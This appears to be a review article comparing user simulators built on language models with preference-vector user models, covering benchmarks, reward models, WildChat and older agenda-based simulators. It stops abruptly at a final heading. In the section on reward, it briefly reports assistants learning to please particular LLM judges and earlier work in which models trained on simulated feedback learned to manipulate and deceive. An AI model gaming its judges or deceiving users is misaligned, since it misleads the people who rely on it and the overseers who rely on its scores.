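# Users simulated by language models, compared with users modelled as preference vectors

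## What is a simulated user, and why do developers of AI assistants need one?

A simulated user is a computer program's imitation of a person who is talking to an AI assistant. Developers use simulated users to test and train assistants because recruiting real people is slow and expensive. The program that writes the user's side of the conversation is called the user simulator. One simulator can produce many simulated users, one per conversation.

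*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short exchange from a log of real chatbot use. Someone asked a chatbot to make a website into a PDF, and the chatbot replied with the steps. The person wrote back "Can you do that for me?", the chatbot apologised that it was a text-based AI, and the conversation ended. The person asked that question only because of the chatbot's first answer. If the chatbot had said at once that it could not make files, the person might have asked for the name of a free converter, or left a turn earlier.

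A fixed list of test questions cannot follow these branches. If a tester replays the person's two messages to a newer assistant, the tester sends "Can you do that for me?" regardless of what the assistant has just written, even if the PDF is already attached. Most standard tests of language models (the programs behind current chatbots, which learn to continue text) avoid this problem by asking a single, complete question and checking the answer.

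Scores from such tests are a poor guide to how well people do with the same model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a widely used test and had people answer them with a chatbot's help. When the models received the full text of each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models to answer the questions, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question alone. Across questions, the correlation between a model's own accuracy and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. People introduced ambiguity that was not in the test, which hurt the stronger model. They also sometimes caught a chatbot's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them.

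Users also change their requests during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, rewrote single test questions as conversations in which the user reveals details late, corrects them or moves on to a related task, and always ends at the original question. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, similarly found that average scores dropped from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues filled up with requests that the user had since withdrawn. Tack and colleagues scripted what the user reveals at each turn, so their result shows that a conversation is harder than a single question, but it leaves out how a user reacts to the assistant's replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*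 (2026) points out that single-turn tests hide effects that build up slowly, and these are the effects for which leaving out the user's reactions matters most.

Developers can hire people to test their assistants, but this is slow and expensive. For *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants. The conversations cost around $10,000 in total and took more than 20 minutes each. Each assistant also needs more than a handful of testers, because people disagree. Among pairs of workers who took the same mathematics problem to the same assistant, 85% gave different ratings. By the time such a study is complete, the developer may have a new version to test. *SimulatorArena* reports that its simulated users cost under 3% as much as the human study.

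### Writing the user's turns and judging the assistant

A simulated user can write the user's messages and can also judge how well the assistant did, as a person would when asked for a rating at the end of a conversation.

Dou and colleagues use separate programs to simulate the user and to rate the assistant. Their simulator receives information that the assistant lacks, such as which steps of a problem the student already understands, and passes it on through conversation. If the assistant already had this information, it could finish the task alone and there would be no need for a simulated user. After the conversation, an LLM judge reads the transcript and scores the assistant from 1 to 10. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades work against given criteria.

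A program may be good at writing a user's messages and bad at rating the assistant's replies, or the reverse. A simulator can write in a convincingly lazy, misspelt style while the judge paired with it rewards long answers that the lazy person would never have read. *SimulatorArena* therefore checks both whether the messages resemble human messages and whether the ratings agree with human ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead trains one model for both tasks, so the model that writes the user's next message also evaluates each reply from the user's point of view. This is attractive because a person may be irritated by a reply and say nothing about it, which a judge that has only the transcript can miss.

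### The user as part of the training environment

Developers need a simulated user for the length of a test, and throughout training if they train the assistant by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, called the reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that scored well. The program's rule for choosing its next action is called its policy. For an assistant, the next action is its next reply, chosen given the conversation so far.

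*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) illustrates the scheme with an assistant that books cinema tickets. The assistant might receive a high reward at the end if the user has the right tickets and a low one if not, with a small penalty for every turn to discourage needlessly long conversations. The assistant's environment is whatever responds to its actions, which in a conversation is the user.

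In a conversation, the user determines what follows the assistant's reply, just as the rules and the opponent in chess determine which position follows a move. Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's "transition function" because the user's behaviour determines how likely each continuation is, given the conversation and the assistant's latest reply. With a different simulator, the same reply leads to a different conversation and possibly a different reward.

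Suppose a simulated user makes a vague request for a cover letter, and the assistant asks what the job is. If the user replies with useful details, the letter improves enough to justify the extra turn. But if simulated users always put every detail in their first message, such questions add a turn without improving the letter, so the assistant learns to stop asking them. It will then guess when real users leave details out, as they often do.

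Logs of past conversations cannot fully replace the simulator. A log records a person's reaction to the reply the chatbot actually gave, but training an assistant requires reactions to the new replies it keeps producing.

The reward usually comes from LLM judges. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, two judges read each finished conversation and a summary, hidden from the assistant, of what the user wanted. The reward was the average of their marks out of ten. A faulty simulator leads the assistant into conversations that real people would not have, but even in realistic conversations, a faulty judge rewards poor replies. Since an assistant can learn to please particular judges, Suh and colleagues used a different set of models to evaluate the results. They also cite earlier work in which models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive.

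### Three families of simulated user

In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) give the field the broad aim of building a program that can produce any action a given user might take while pursuing a given task with a given system. The action may be a click or an essay, and the three families of model relevant here differ greatly in which actions they can produce.

A preference vector is a short list of numbers that represents a person's tastes. Recommender systems, which choose the films or posts a person sees next, infer the numbers from what that person has clicked, watched or rated, and use them to predict the next click. In theoretical work, the content can also change the numbers, so that watching many horror films increases the modelled taste for horror. A user modelled this way produces choices or ratings, not text.

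Agenda-based simulators hold conversations, but only narrow ones. Their designers give them a goal (such as buying three tickets for tomorrow's showing), an ordered stack of things still to say, and rules for updating the stack after each reply from the system.

The newest family of simulated users consists of language models playing users. A role-playing simulator is a general-purpose model instructed to act as a user, often with a persona (a written description of the person to play). A fine-tuned simulator has been trained further on real users' messages. Both kinds can ask for anything in any words, object, change the subject or end the conversation.

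That freedom makes the simulated user harder to control. A researcher can raise one number in a preference vector and trace the effects exactly, but can't be sure of doing the same after adding "you are sceptical" to a persona. Two of the weaknesses Balog and Zhai list are that language-model simulators may behave in ways no real user would, and that it is hard to hold them to human limits on reasoning. For example, a model that can solve an equation may have to play a student who can't.

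### Belief, goal, trust and reliance

A belief is what a user takes to be true, or how far they agree with a claim. For example, a user's belief changes if they are sure that antibiotics cure colds, then become doubtful when the assistant explains that viruses cause colds.

A goal is what the user wants to get out of the conversation. Tack and colleagues use the example of a person who asks for a restaurant in New York, narrows this to Brooklyn, and then wants to book a table instead of finding one. If the same person mentions halfway through that they are vegan, their goal has not changed, because they were vegan all along and the assistant has only just found out. The difference matters in a test because a good assistant should discard the old location but keep taking the diet into account.

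Trust is the user's expectation that the assistant is competent and honest. It might fall when an accountant spots a wrong tax rate in one reply and starts to doubt the legal advice in the previous one. Reliance is whether the user acts on what the assistant says. It falls if the accountant pasted the first three answers into a report but checks the fourth elsewhere before using it.

People's reliance on a chatbot may not match their trust in it. In pilot runs for *ChatBench*, people working on college mathematics questions relied heavily on the chatbot, tending to accept its first answer with little further discussion. They may have trusted it, or they may have had no better idea of the answer, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

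Belief, goal and trust are latent states, which a model of a user may track but nobody can observe directly. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to generate such states, including the user's stance and emotion, before it writes a response. An LLM judge then scores each state for consistency with what the real person wrote. The only evidence for these states is still the text. The person who wanted a PDF may have lost faith in the chatbot, lost interest in the PDF or opened another program, and the log is consistent with all three.

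### WildChat

Much of the evidence about how real people talk to chatbots comes from a single corpus, *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, collected from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or other writing help, and 7% with a request for coding help.

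Researchers use the corpus both to train simulators and to check them, so its peculiarities affect both. The users chose a free, anonymous service, and nobody asked them what they believed or whether they trusted the answers. A tenth of their messages triggered at least one of two automatic toxicity filters. Suh and colleagues began from a version without the flagged conversations, which leaves a simulator few examples of abusive users to learn from.

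A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is larger but messier. Suh and colleagues removed conversations that opened with heavily repeated wording, and lost about three-quarters of the English conversations left after earlier cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which examines how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and discards everything from September 2024 on. Before that cut, its filtered data hold roughly 1.4 conversations per internet address, too few to follow a typical person from one week to the next.

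### Two suspected failures

Most role-playing simulators are AI assistants playing the part of a user. They were trained to be helpful, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the other party, and reduced variety of wording and meaning among the faults they carry over. Simulated users may therefore give in too easily and be too similar to one another.

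A simulated user who is too easily persuaded can make an assistant look better than it is. A developer testing a health assistant might see nine in ten simulated users abandon a false belief after one paragraph of explanation, release the assistant, and find that real patients argue. Such users can also make an assistant look worse than it is, since a test for manipulation would flag arguments that sway simulated users but hardly any real people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a related fault, over-cooperation. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when a role-playing simulator made the requests, and 57.4% when a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat made them less directly. The fine-tuned simulator's messages were closer to those of real people, though neither score comes from tests with them.

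If a thousand simulated users phrase things the same way and object at the same point, a developer learns little more from them than from a few dozen. The sample may also leave out the confused, hostile or unusually stubborn users who cause trouble after release. Naous and colleagues found that 94% of the words in real users' opening messages were distinct by their measure, compared with 74% when GPT-4o played the user. An assistant trained with simulated users who are too alike can learn their habits and do badly with everyone else.

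A simulator with either fault can still be useful. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that a simulation need not be perfect to be useful, and a developer who only wants to rank two assistants can tolerate simulated users who flatter both equally. But a pliable user helps an assistant that asserts things confidently more than it helps one that asks questions, and this may reverse the ranking.

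## What can a simulated user represent that a preference vector cannot?

A user simulated by a language model can have a particular belief, a reason for it, and a request that changes halfway through the conversation, whereas a preference vector records only how much a person likes each kind of thing.

### A user whose tastes move

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a user's tastes as a vector p and an item, such as a film, as a vector q. Each coordinate can stand for an attribute, such as a genre. Both vectors have length one, so only their directions matter. The user's affinity for the item is the inner product p·q, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

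After the user has watched the item, the model replaces p with

p + η(p·q)q

and rescales the result to length one. The number η, called the step size, sets how strongly content acts on the user. If the user likes the item, p turns towards it. If the affinity is negative, p turns away. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation: people who already agree with something come to agree with it more, and people who disagree harden too.

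Suppose the first coordinate is a taste for horror and the second is a taste for comedy. A user with p = (0.6, 0.8) sees a pure horror film, q = (1, 0), and then more films like it. The starting affinity is 0.60. With η = 0.5, the first film adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the horror coordinate, which gives (0.9, 0.8). Dividing this vector by its length, 1.20, gives (0.75, 0.66).

| Films watched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
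|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for horror | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Affinity for comedy | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The user has not seen a single comedy, yet their taste for comedy has almost disappeared. This happens because the rescaling lets one taste grow only by shrinking the others.

### What the model can prove

After t viewings of the same item with a constant step η, the quantity 1/(p·q)² − 1 is (1 + η)^(−2t) times its starting value. The user therefore converges to the item if the starting affinity was positive, and to its exact opposite if it was negative. In the example, the quantity starts at 1.78 and is about 58 times smaller after five films. The paper's first proposition gives the exponent as −t, which would make the affinity 0.90 after five films, but its proof gives −2t, which matches the table.

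This makes high affinity almost trivial to achieve. Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's regret, which is the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 over all viewings. In the example the shortfalls are 0.40, 0.25, 0.14 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 0.92, however many films follow. The total would also be finite for any other item the user mildly likes at the start. The recommender needs to learn almost nothing about the user, because the user changes to fit the item. If a service shows each user the nearest item in its catalogue, users who began with different tastes but have the same nearest item end up with the same tastes. The paper calls this mode collapse.

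Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a second objective, leaving the user's tastes where they were. Repeatedly recommending one item fails at this, even if it is the closest in the catalogue to the user's tastes, except in special cases such as an affinity of exactly zero. After five horror films, the inner product of the user's current and initial tastes has fallen from 1 to 0.73. A random mix can do better. If the user's tastes lie midway between two fairly similar films and the service chooses between them by coin toss each evening, the two pulls cancel on average. Dean and Morgenstern prove that such a mix can, with high probability, keep tastes close to where they began. The proof requires that the user becomes less sensitive over time, and that the catalogue has suitable items on different sides of the user's tastes, so that no single item has to make up too much of the mix.

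The service also needs the user's starting tastes, but by the time the user rates an item, viewing it has already changed those tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that noiseless ratings still identify the starting tastes, at least among nearby candidates, if the items shown cover every dimension.

Researchers still build models of this kind. In *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), each person's sensitivity to recommendations depends on their prior beliefs. The paper shows that sending everyone the same recommendation can leave the network with two stable outcomes, and it derives the best recommendations to send when people are targeted individually.

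All of these theorems assume a rule for how preferences change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), modellers either borrow these rules from existing theory or learn them from data. Dean and Morgenstern borrowed theirs from work on opinion polarisation, so they prove what would happen if people's preferences followed that rule, but leave open whether they do.

### The same user in a conversation

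Now suppose the same person asks an assistant for a horror film to watch tonight. The assistant suggests one and mentions that it is based on a real court case, which the user did not know. Then the user's sister rings to ask if her twelve-year-old can come over, so the user asks for something the boy can watch too. The assistant says the first film is fine because it has a 12 certificate. The user looks it up, finds that its certificate is an 18, and tells the assistant. The assistant apologises and suggests a comedy. The user asks what certificate the comedy has and where the assistant got that information.

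A recommender that infers tastes from behaviour would lower the horror coordinate after the user turned down a horror film. But the user turned it down because of the boy, and may well want it next week. Applying Dean and Morgenstern's rule to each film mentioned would raise the horror coordinate instead, although the user has not watched anything. Neither update can represent the court case, the visitor or the wrong certificate.

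After the assistant gives the wrong certificate, the user asks for a source, although their strong taste for comedy predicts that they will accept the comedy. The preference-vector model represents a user only by p, so two users with the same p react identically to the same item, whatever happened to them before. But two people with identical tastes may write quite different next messages if one of them has just caught the assistant in an error.

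### Adding coordinates for belief, goal and trust

A defender of vectors can reply that the coordinates can represent beliefs as well as tastes. Theorists have long treated a belief as a single number. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes two standard rules for how that number changes. In the French–DeGroot model, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions in their network. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a lasting pull towards the person's first opinion, and has considerable empirical support.

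Averaging of this kind could model the conversation about the film. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the film suits a twelve-year-old, and the assistant says that it does. If the user gives the assistant's claim a weight of one half, the belief rises to 60%. This weight is a natural measure of trust. If the wrong certificate cuts it to one tenth, a similar claim about the next film raises the user's belief only from 20% to 28%. With another coordinate to switch the goal from a film for one to a film for two, and a rule that makes the user ask for a source whenever trust is low, five or six numbers would reproduce the whole exchange.

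The vector fails here partly because it is short, but mainly because its coordinates stand for the wrong things. The harder problem is that the modeller has to choose the coordinates before the conversation starts. If the user rejected the comedy because its lead actor was a former colleague, the numbers above could not represent that reason. A language model does not need coordinates chosen in advance, since anything in the transcript can affect the next message.

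Designers of language-model simulators have also begun to keep an explicit record of the user's state. *ARGUS* (2026) calls most of these simulators stateless, meaning that the model reads the goal and the conversation so far and writes the next message in a single step. The alternative is to update this record first and then write the message from it. Like Dean and Morgenstern's model, such a simulator has a state, a rule for updating it and a response that depends on it.

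Wu and colleagues organise their records under the headings belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. The first two come from the Belief–Desire–Intention framework, an older way of describing how agents reason. The template in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) records the user's current trust and what raised or lowered it, changes of belief and the evidence that caused them, and a long-term goal separate from the short-term intent. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) splits the goal into parts and tracks the status of each one at every turn.

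A preference vector might record a user's trust in the assistant as 0.1, while a simulated user's written state could say that trust is lower because the assistant gave an 18 film a 12 certificate. The reason affects which of the assistant's later claims the user checks. A user who thinks the assistant is careless about certificates will check certificates, while one who thinks it makes things up will check everything. A single trust score can't distinguish these two users. The modeller could add a separate score for every subject, which would be manageable for a film service, but nobody knows in advance which subjects will come up with a general assistant.

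### A few weights per user

The strongest current case for using few dimensions comes from attempts to personalise assistants. Developers commonly train an assistant with a reward model, a program that scores replies as people would. It learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's.

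An ordinary reward model gives everyone the same scores. A low-rank reward model computes a few base scores for each reply, shared by all users, and gives each user a short vector of weights:

reward for user u = w₁ × (base score 1) + w₂ × (base score 2) + …

Suppose the base scores measure brevity and warmth, with reply A scoring 2 and 0, and reply B scoring 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values A at 1.6 and B at 0.2, so picks A about 80% of the time. A user with the weights reversed picks A about 40% of the time. Such a model can score free text on any subject, so it is a much stronger alternative to a simulated user than a table of film genres is, but it cannot write the user's messages.

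In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 answers, choosing each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. They found little benefit in using more than about six base scores. In a test with 28 volunteers, they set each person's weights from 15 comparisons. In another 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's default reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

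Short vectors even did better than users' own descriptions of what they wanted. Participants in PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, had written their own instructions for an assistant. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised replies 61.9% of the time. Replies chosen with Shenfeld and colleagues' weights did so 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants supplied the extra preference labels and judged the replies, which may have favoured weights fitted to such labels. The base scores in the volunteer test also came from simulated users, each with two traits drawn from a list of seven attributes. Users this simple probably wouldn't need many dimensions.

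*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. The bound depends on the number of comparisons and the number of people who made them. Collecting more comparisons from the same people lowers the bound only so far, because those people may not be typical. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn person.

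The evidence from real people has since weakened. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that its low-rank model predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, against 62.5% for one reward model shared by everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted chosen replies as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model without personalisation. Bose and colleagues indicated in correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures.

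Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, the shared part predicted choices about three percentage points more accurately than the pretrained model. Deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point there and made no reliable difference on PRISM. The personal part did not help even when the test was restricted to users with at least 200 comparisons. The method did work on artificial users with strong planted differences, where a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices and a single shared set predicted 52%.

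Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, which re-ran several of these methods on PRISM. A shared reward model scored 60.1%, the method of Bose and colleagues 60.0%, and Lee and Kweon's method, which represents each user by a range of plausible weights, 61.8%. On artificial users with very diverse preferences, Lee and Kweon's method beat the shared model by a much wider margin, 95.3% to 90.4%.

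People may differ less in these comparisons than artificial users do. They may also differ in ways that a fixed set of weights can't express, and Eldagla and colleagues say that their result does not rule this out. Someone who wants short answers when cooking and long ones when studying may show no preference about length when their choices are averaged over a month. To capture this person, a model would have to represent their goal each time, which was missing from the film example. Lee and colleagues leave to future work preferences that depend on the question and preferences that change over time.

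### What a written state gives up

Researchers can estimate a user's preference vector from behaviour. Once the base scores are fixed, finding the user's weights is an ordinary regression problem with a single best answer, and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues also tracks the uncertainty in that answer. No comparable procedure exists for finding the sentence that best describes a person, or for estimating how far a description such as "somewhat sceptical" might be from the truth.

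A preference vector can be hard to estimate. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, tried to recover the five weights of artificial users from limited comparisons. The estimate's cosine similarity to the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was 0.99 for a user who cared mostly about two qualities and 0.87 for a user who cared equally about all five.

The individual numbers in a preference vector may also have no fixed meaning. Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. note that one can blend the base scores into new ones and adjust every user's weights to compensate, without changing any prediction. The data therefore determine how each user would score each reply, but they don't establish that the third weight, for example, is about warmth. The entries in a simulated user's written state do have clear labels, but they aren't reliably measured.

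Representing users in text also means giving up proofs about how their tastes change. Dean and Morgenstern can calculate a preference vector user's tastes after a million films. With a language model, a researcher has to run the conversations and observe what happens, and the findings apply to that model with that prompt. A model may even write the update to the user's state. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), one version of the simulator has a model read the latest exchange and rewrite the user's record to reflect any change.

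A language model can also write behaviour that contradicts its own description of the user. For example, it can record that the user's trust is low and then write a message that thanks the assistant and accepts its next claim. This can't happen in a vector model, which calculates the response from the state. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulator evaluate each reply before it writes the user's next message. This puts the evaluation in the model's context but doesn't guarantee that the message will reflect it.

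One experiment suggests that a language model can predict a user's choices poorly even when it is shown examples of them. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices made by an artificial user and asked them to predict more. Both did no better than chance, while weights fitted to the same number of choices were right about 70% of the time. Those models date from 2024, and the task suited the weights because each artificial user liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its number of adverbs, and added them up exactly as a low-rank model would.

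By contrast, the ranking model in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) received a profile of the user's content and no record of their choices between replies. It still picked text that overlapped more with a reference text than the low-rank methods of Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues did, on every dataset in the comparison. A user's writing can evidently contain information that a handful of their choices does not.

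A designer can also combine the two approaches, for example by storing the user's beliefs in a Bayesian network (a set of linked probabilities with explicit rules for updating them) and using a language model to generate the wording.

### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

"High-dimensional" can refer to the length of the description, the size of the network or the number of ways in which users actually differ, so it is ambiguous to say that simulated users are high-dimensional and preference vectors are low-dimensional.

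The most obvious difference is that a simulated user can have a much longer description. The film example used two numbers, and low-rank models often use fewer than ten, while a persona or written state may fill a page.

The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues used has about eight billion parameters and represents each reply by 4,096 numbers. All users share this network, whose size is an engineering choice. The size limits which differences the network could express, but it is little evidence of which ones the network does express.

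Researchers have to observe what users do to count the ways in which they differ. One measure is the effective rank, which counts independent directions of variation and gives less weight to the minor ones. If two directions account for equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4. Eldagla and colleagues applied it to eleven qualities of a reply, including confidence, fluency and creativity, and got 3.5. Two of the eleven, safety and values, were almost the same direction. Someone who wrote personas by setting all eleven might think they could vary the personas in eleven independent ways, when they could vary them in only three or four.

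The three counts can differ widely within a single system. Eldagla and colleagues' main experiments used 4,096 numbers for each reply and typically eight weights for each user, but the differences between users' weights did not help predict their choices. Similarly, a very large model given long, varied personas could still simulate users who behave much alike, and the measured variety of simulated users gives some reason to worry about this.

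## How did simulators work before language models?

Before language models, researchers built simulators that kept an explicit state, as a preference vector does, but could also converse about one narrow task, such as finding a restaurant. Most of these simulators exchanged dialogue acts with the system instead of sentences. A dialogue act consists of a label for the message's purpose and the message's content. For example, "I'd like something in the north" becomes inform(area = north), and "What's the phone number?" becomes request(phone).

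Some of the earliest simulators were little more than tables giving the probability of each user act after each system act. Schatzmann and Young (2009) note in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* that these users kept changing their goals, repeating themselves and contradicting what they had asked for. They did so because the table took account of only the system's last act.

### A goal and a stack

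Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made under uncertainty, such as when a system may have misheard the user.) The goal consists of constraints, which describe the place the user wants, and requests, which are the facts the user wants to know about it. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts the user has yet to perform. The simulator adds and removes acts at the top of the stack.

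At the start, the simulator draws a goal at random. It turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act, and puts a goodbye at the bottom. Each exchange then has three steps:

1. The simulator pops a few acts off the top of the stack, and these make up the user's message. The number is random, but usually small.
2. When the system replies, the simulator updates the goal. It fills in any request that the reply answers, and may add or change a constraint.
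3. The simulator then updates the agenda to suit the new goal. Each item in the reply can push one act onto the stack, such as a correction if the system has misunderstood. A clean-up removes duplicates and requests that the system has already answered.

### A restaurant booking, turn by turn

Suppose the user wants an Ethiopian restaurant in the north for four people at 8 pm, and needs to know its name and a booking reference. The table shows the agenda just before each of the user's turns. Bold marks the acts the simulator pops in that turn.

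| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **inform: Ethiopian** | **inform: north** | **inform: Indian** | **inform: four people** | **goodbye** |
| | **inform: north** | inform: cheap | **inform: cheap** | **inform: 8 pm** | |
| | inform: four people | inform: four people | inform: four people | **request: reference** | |
| | inform: 8 pm | inform: 8 pm | inform: 8 pm | goodbye | |
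| | request: name | request: name | request: name | | |
| | request: reference | request: reference | request: reference | | |
| Bottom | goodbye | goodbye | goodbye | | |

In turn 1 the user asks for an Ethiopian restaurant in the north. The system misrecognises this as the south and asks about the price range. The user's goal doesn't include a price, so the simulator adds the constraint "cheap" and pushes an act onto the stack to answer the question. It also pushes a correction of the area, which ends up on top, so in turn 2 the user corrects only the area. The answer about price stays on the stack for later, which gives the simulated user a simple kind of memory.

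The system then reports that there is no Ethiopian restaurant in the north. In the design of Schatzmann and colleagues, such a report can, with some probability, change a constraint in the goal to a different value or to "don't care". Here the food changes from Ethiopian to Indian, and the simulator pushes an act to tell the system. In turn 3 the user asks for Indian food and mentions the price.

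The system offers a cheap Indian restaurant in the north and gives its name, so the clean-up deletes the request for the name. In turn 4 the user gives the number of people and the time, and asks for the booking reference. The system supplies it, and the user says goodbye.

### What can change in such a user

Only the user's progress and constraints can change during the conversation. The agenda and the answered requests record the progress, and the designer's rules limit how the constraints can change.

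The simulated user has no beliefs about the world. When the system reported that there was no Ethiopian restaurant in the north, the report triggered a rule that switched the user's request to Indian food. The same switch would have happened if the report had been false, whereas a person who had eaten at an Ethiopian restaurant there the week before would have objected.

The simulator also doesn't model the user's confidence in the system. The probability of each reaction depends on the system's latest act and the user's goal, so the user corrects a fifth mistake about the area the same way as the first. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, by Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, describes a simulator with a setting for how cautiously the user gives out information, but this setting doesn't change in response to the system's behaviour.

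An agenda-based simulator can include a model of the user's tastes. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) uses a preference model to construct the goal, which is what the user wants, and an agenda to determine how the user asks for it.

### Fitting the agenda to real conversations

Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, because developers of a new system have no conversations to learn from. They used the simulator to train a tourist-information system. In a trial with 40 real people, the system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, although its word error rate was about 30%.

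Fitting the probabilities to real conversations is harder because nobody can observe a person's agenda. Schatzmann, Thomson and Young's *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* uses each message to rule out agendas. If a person says "No, beer please", every agenda without that correction at the top is impossible. The algorithm weights the remaining agendas by their probability, uses them to re-estimate the simulator's settings, and repeats. There are more than 10^20 possible agendas, so the method groups the system's acts into 20 kinds of situation and the user's reactions into 20 kinds, which leaves only 400 probabilities to estimate. Researchers can therefore estimate an agenda from behaviour, as they can a preference vector. The drawback is that the fitted simulator changes goals by fixed rules, and its users cannot give up a constraint.

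Schatzmann and Young trained one system on a fitted simulator and another on a hand-set one, and had 36 people try both. Each conversation earned 100 points for complete success, minus one point per turn. The system trained on the fitted simulator averaged 83.15 points, and the other averaged 72.21.

Neither simulator predicted people's scores well. When the system understood people almost perfectly, their conversations scored about 80, but the hand-set simulator had predicted about 95 and the fitted one less than 60. Although the fitted simulator's prediction was further off, training with it produced a better system. This may be because its behaviour was more varied, which prepared the system for more of what people do.

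A system trained with artificial speech-recognition errors also did better in the simulated tests than one trained without them, but real users did better on most measures with the system trained without them. Real users coped with such errors much better than the simulated users did.

Keizer and colleagues found a similar conflict between matching recorded behaviour and training a good system. Their simulator made a random choice at 23 points. When they made it always take the most likely option, its acts overlapped more with those of real users (an F-score of 47 out of 100, against 40 with random choices). But a system trained on this predictable simulated user did significantly worse with simulated users whose behaviour varied. Keizer and colleagues did not test the systems on people.

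### Neural simulators

Researchers also tried to learn the user's behaviour from recorded conversations instead of writing rules for it. Gao and colleagues describe a neural network from 2016 that takes a summary of each turn so far as input and produces the user's next message. Each summary includes the system's last act, any conflict with the user's goal, and the state of each constraint and request. The goal stays fixed throughout the conversation.

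In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) point out that many of the people in the recordings changed their goals. They trained their own network on 1,609 conversations about restaurants and allowed its goals to change. But a separate component still changes the goal when the system says that nothing matches, so the network learned what people say next and how they word it, but not when they change their minds.

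By 2023 the networks used in simulators included early language models. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator built on T5, a language model pretrained on general text. The simulator retrieves similar past conversations for guidance. It estimates the user's satisfaction as well as choosing their next act, so it at least roughly represents how the user feels about the system.

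### Swapping the simulators

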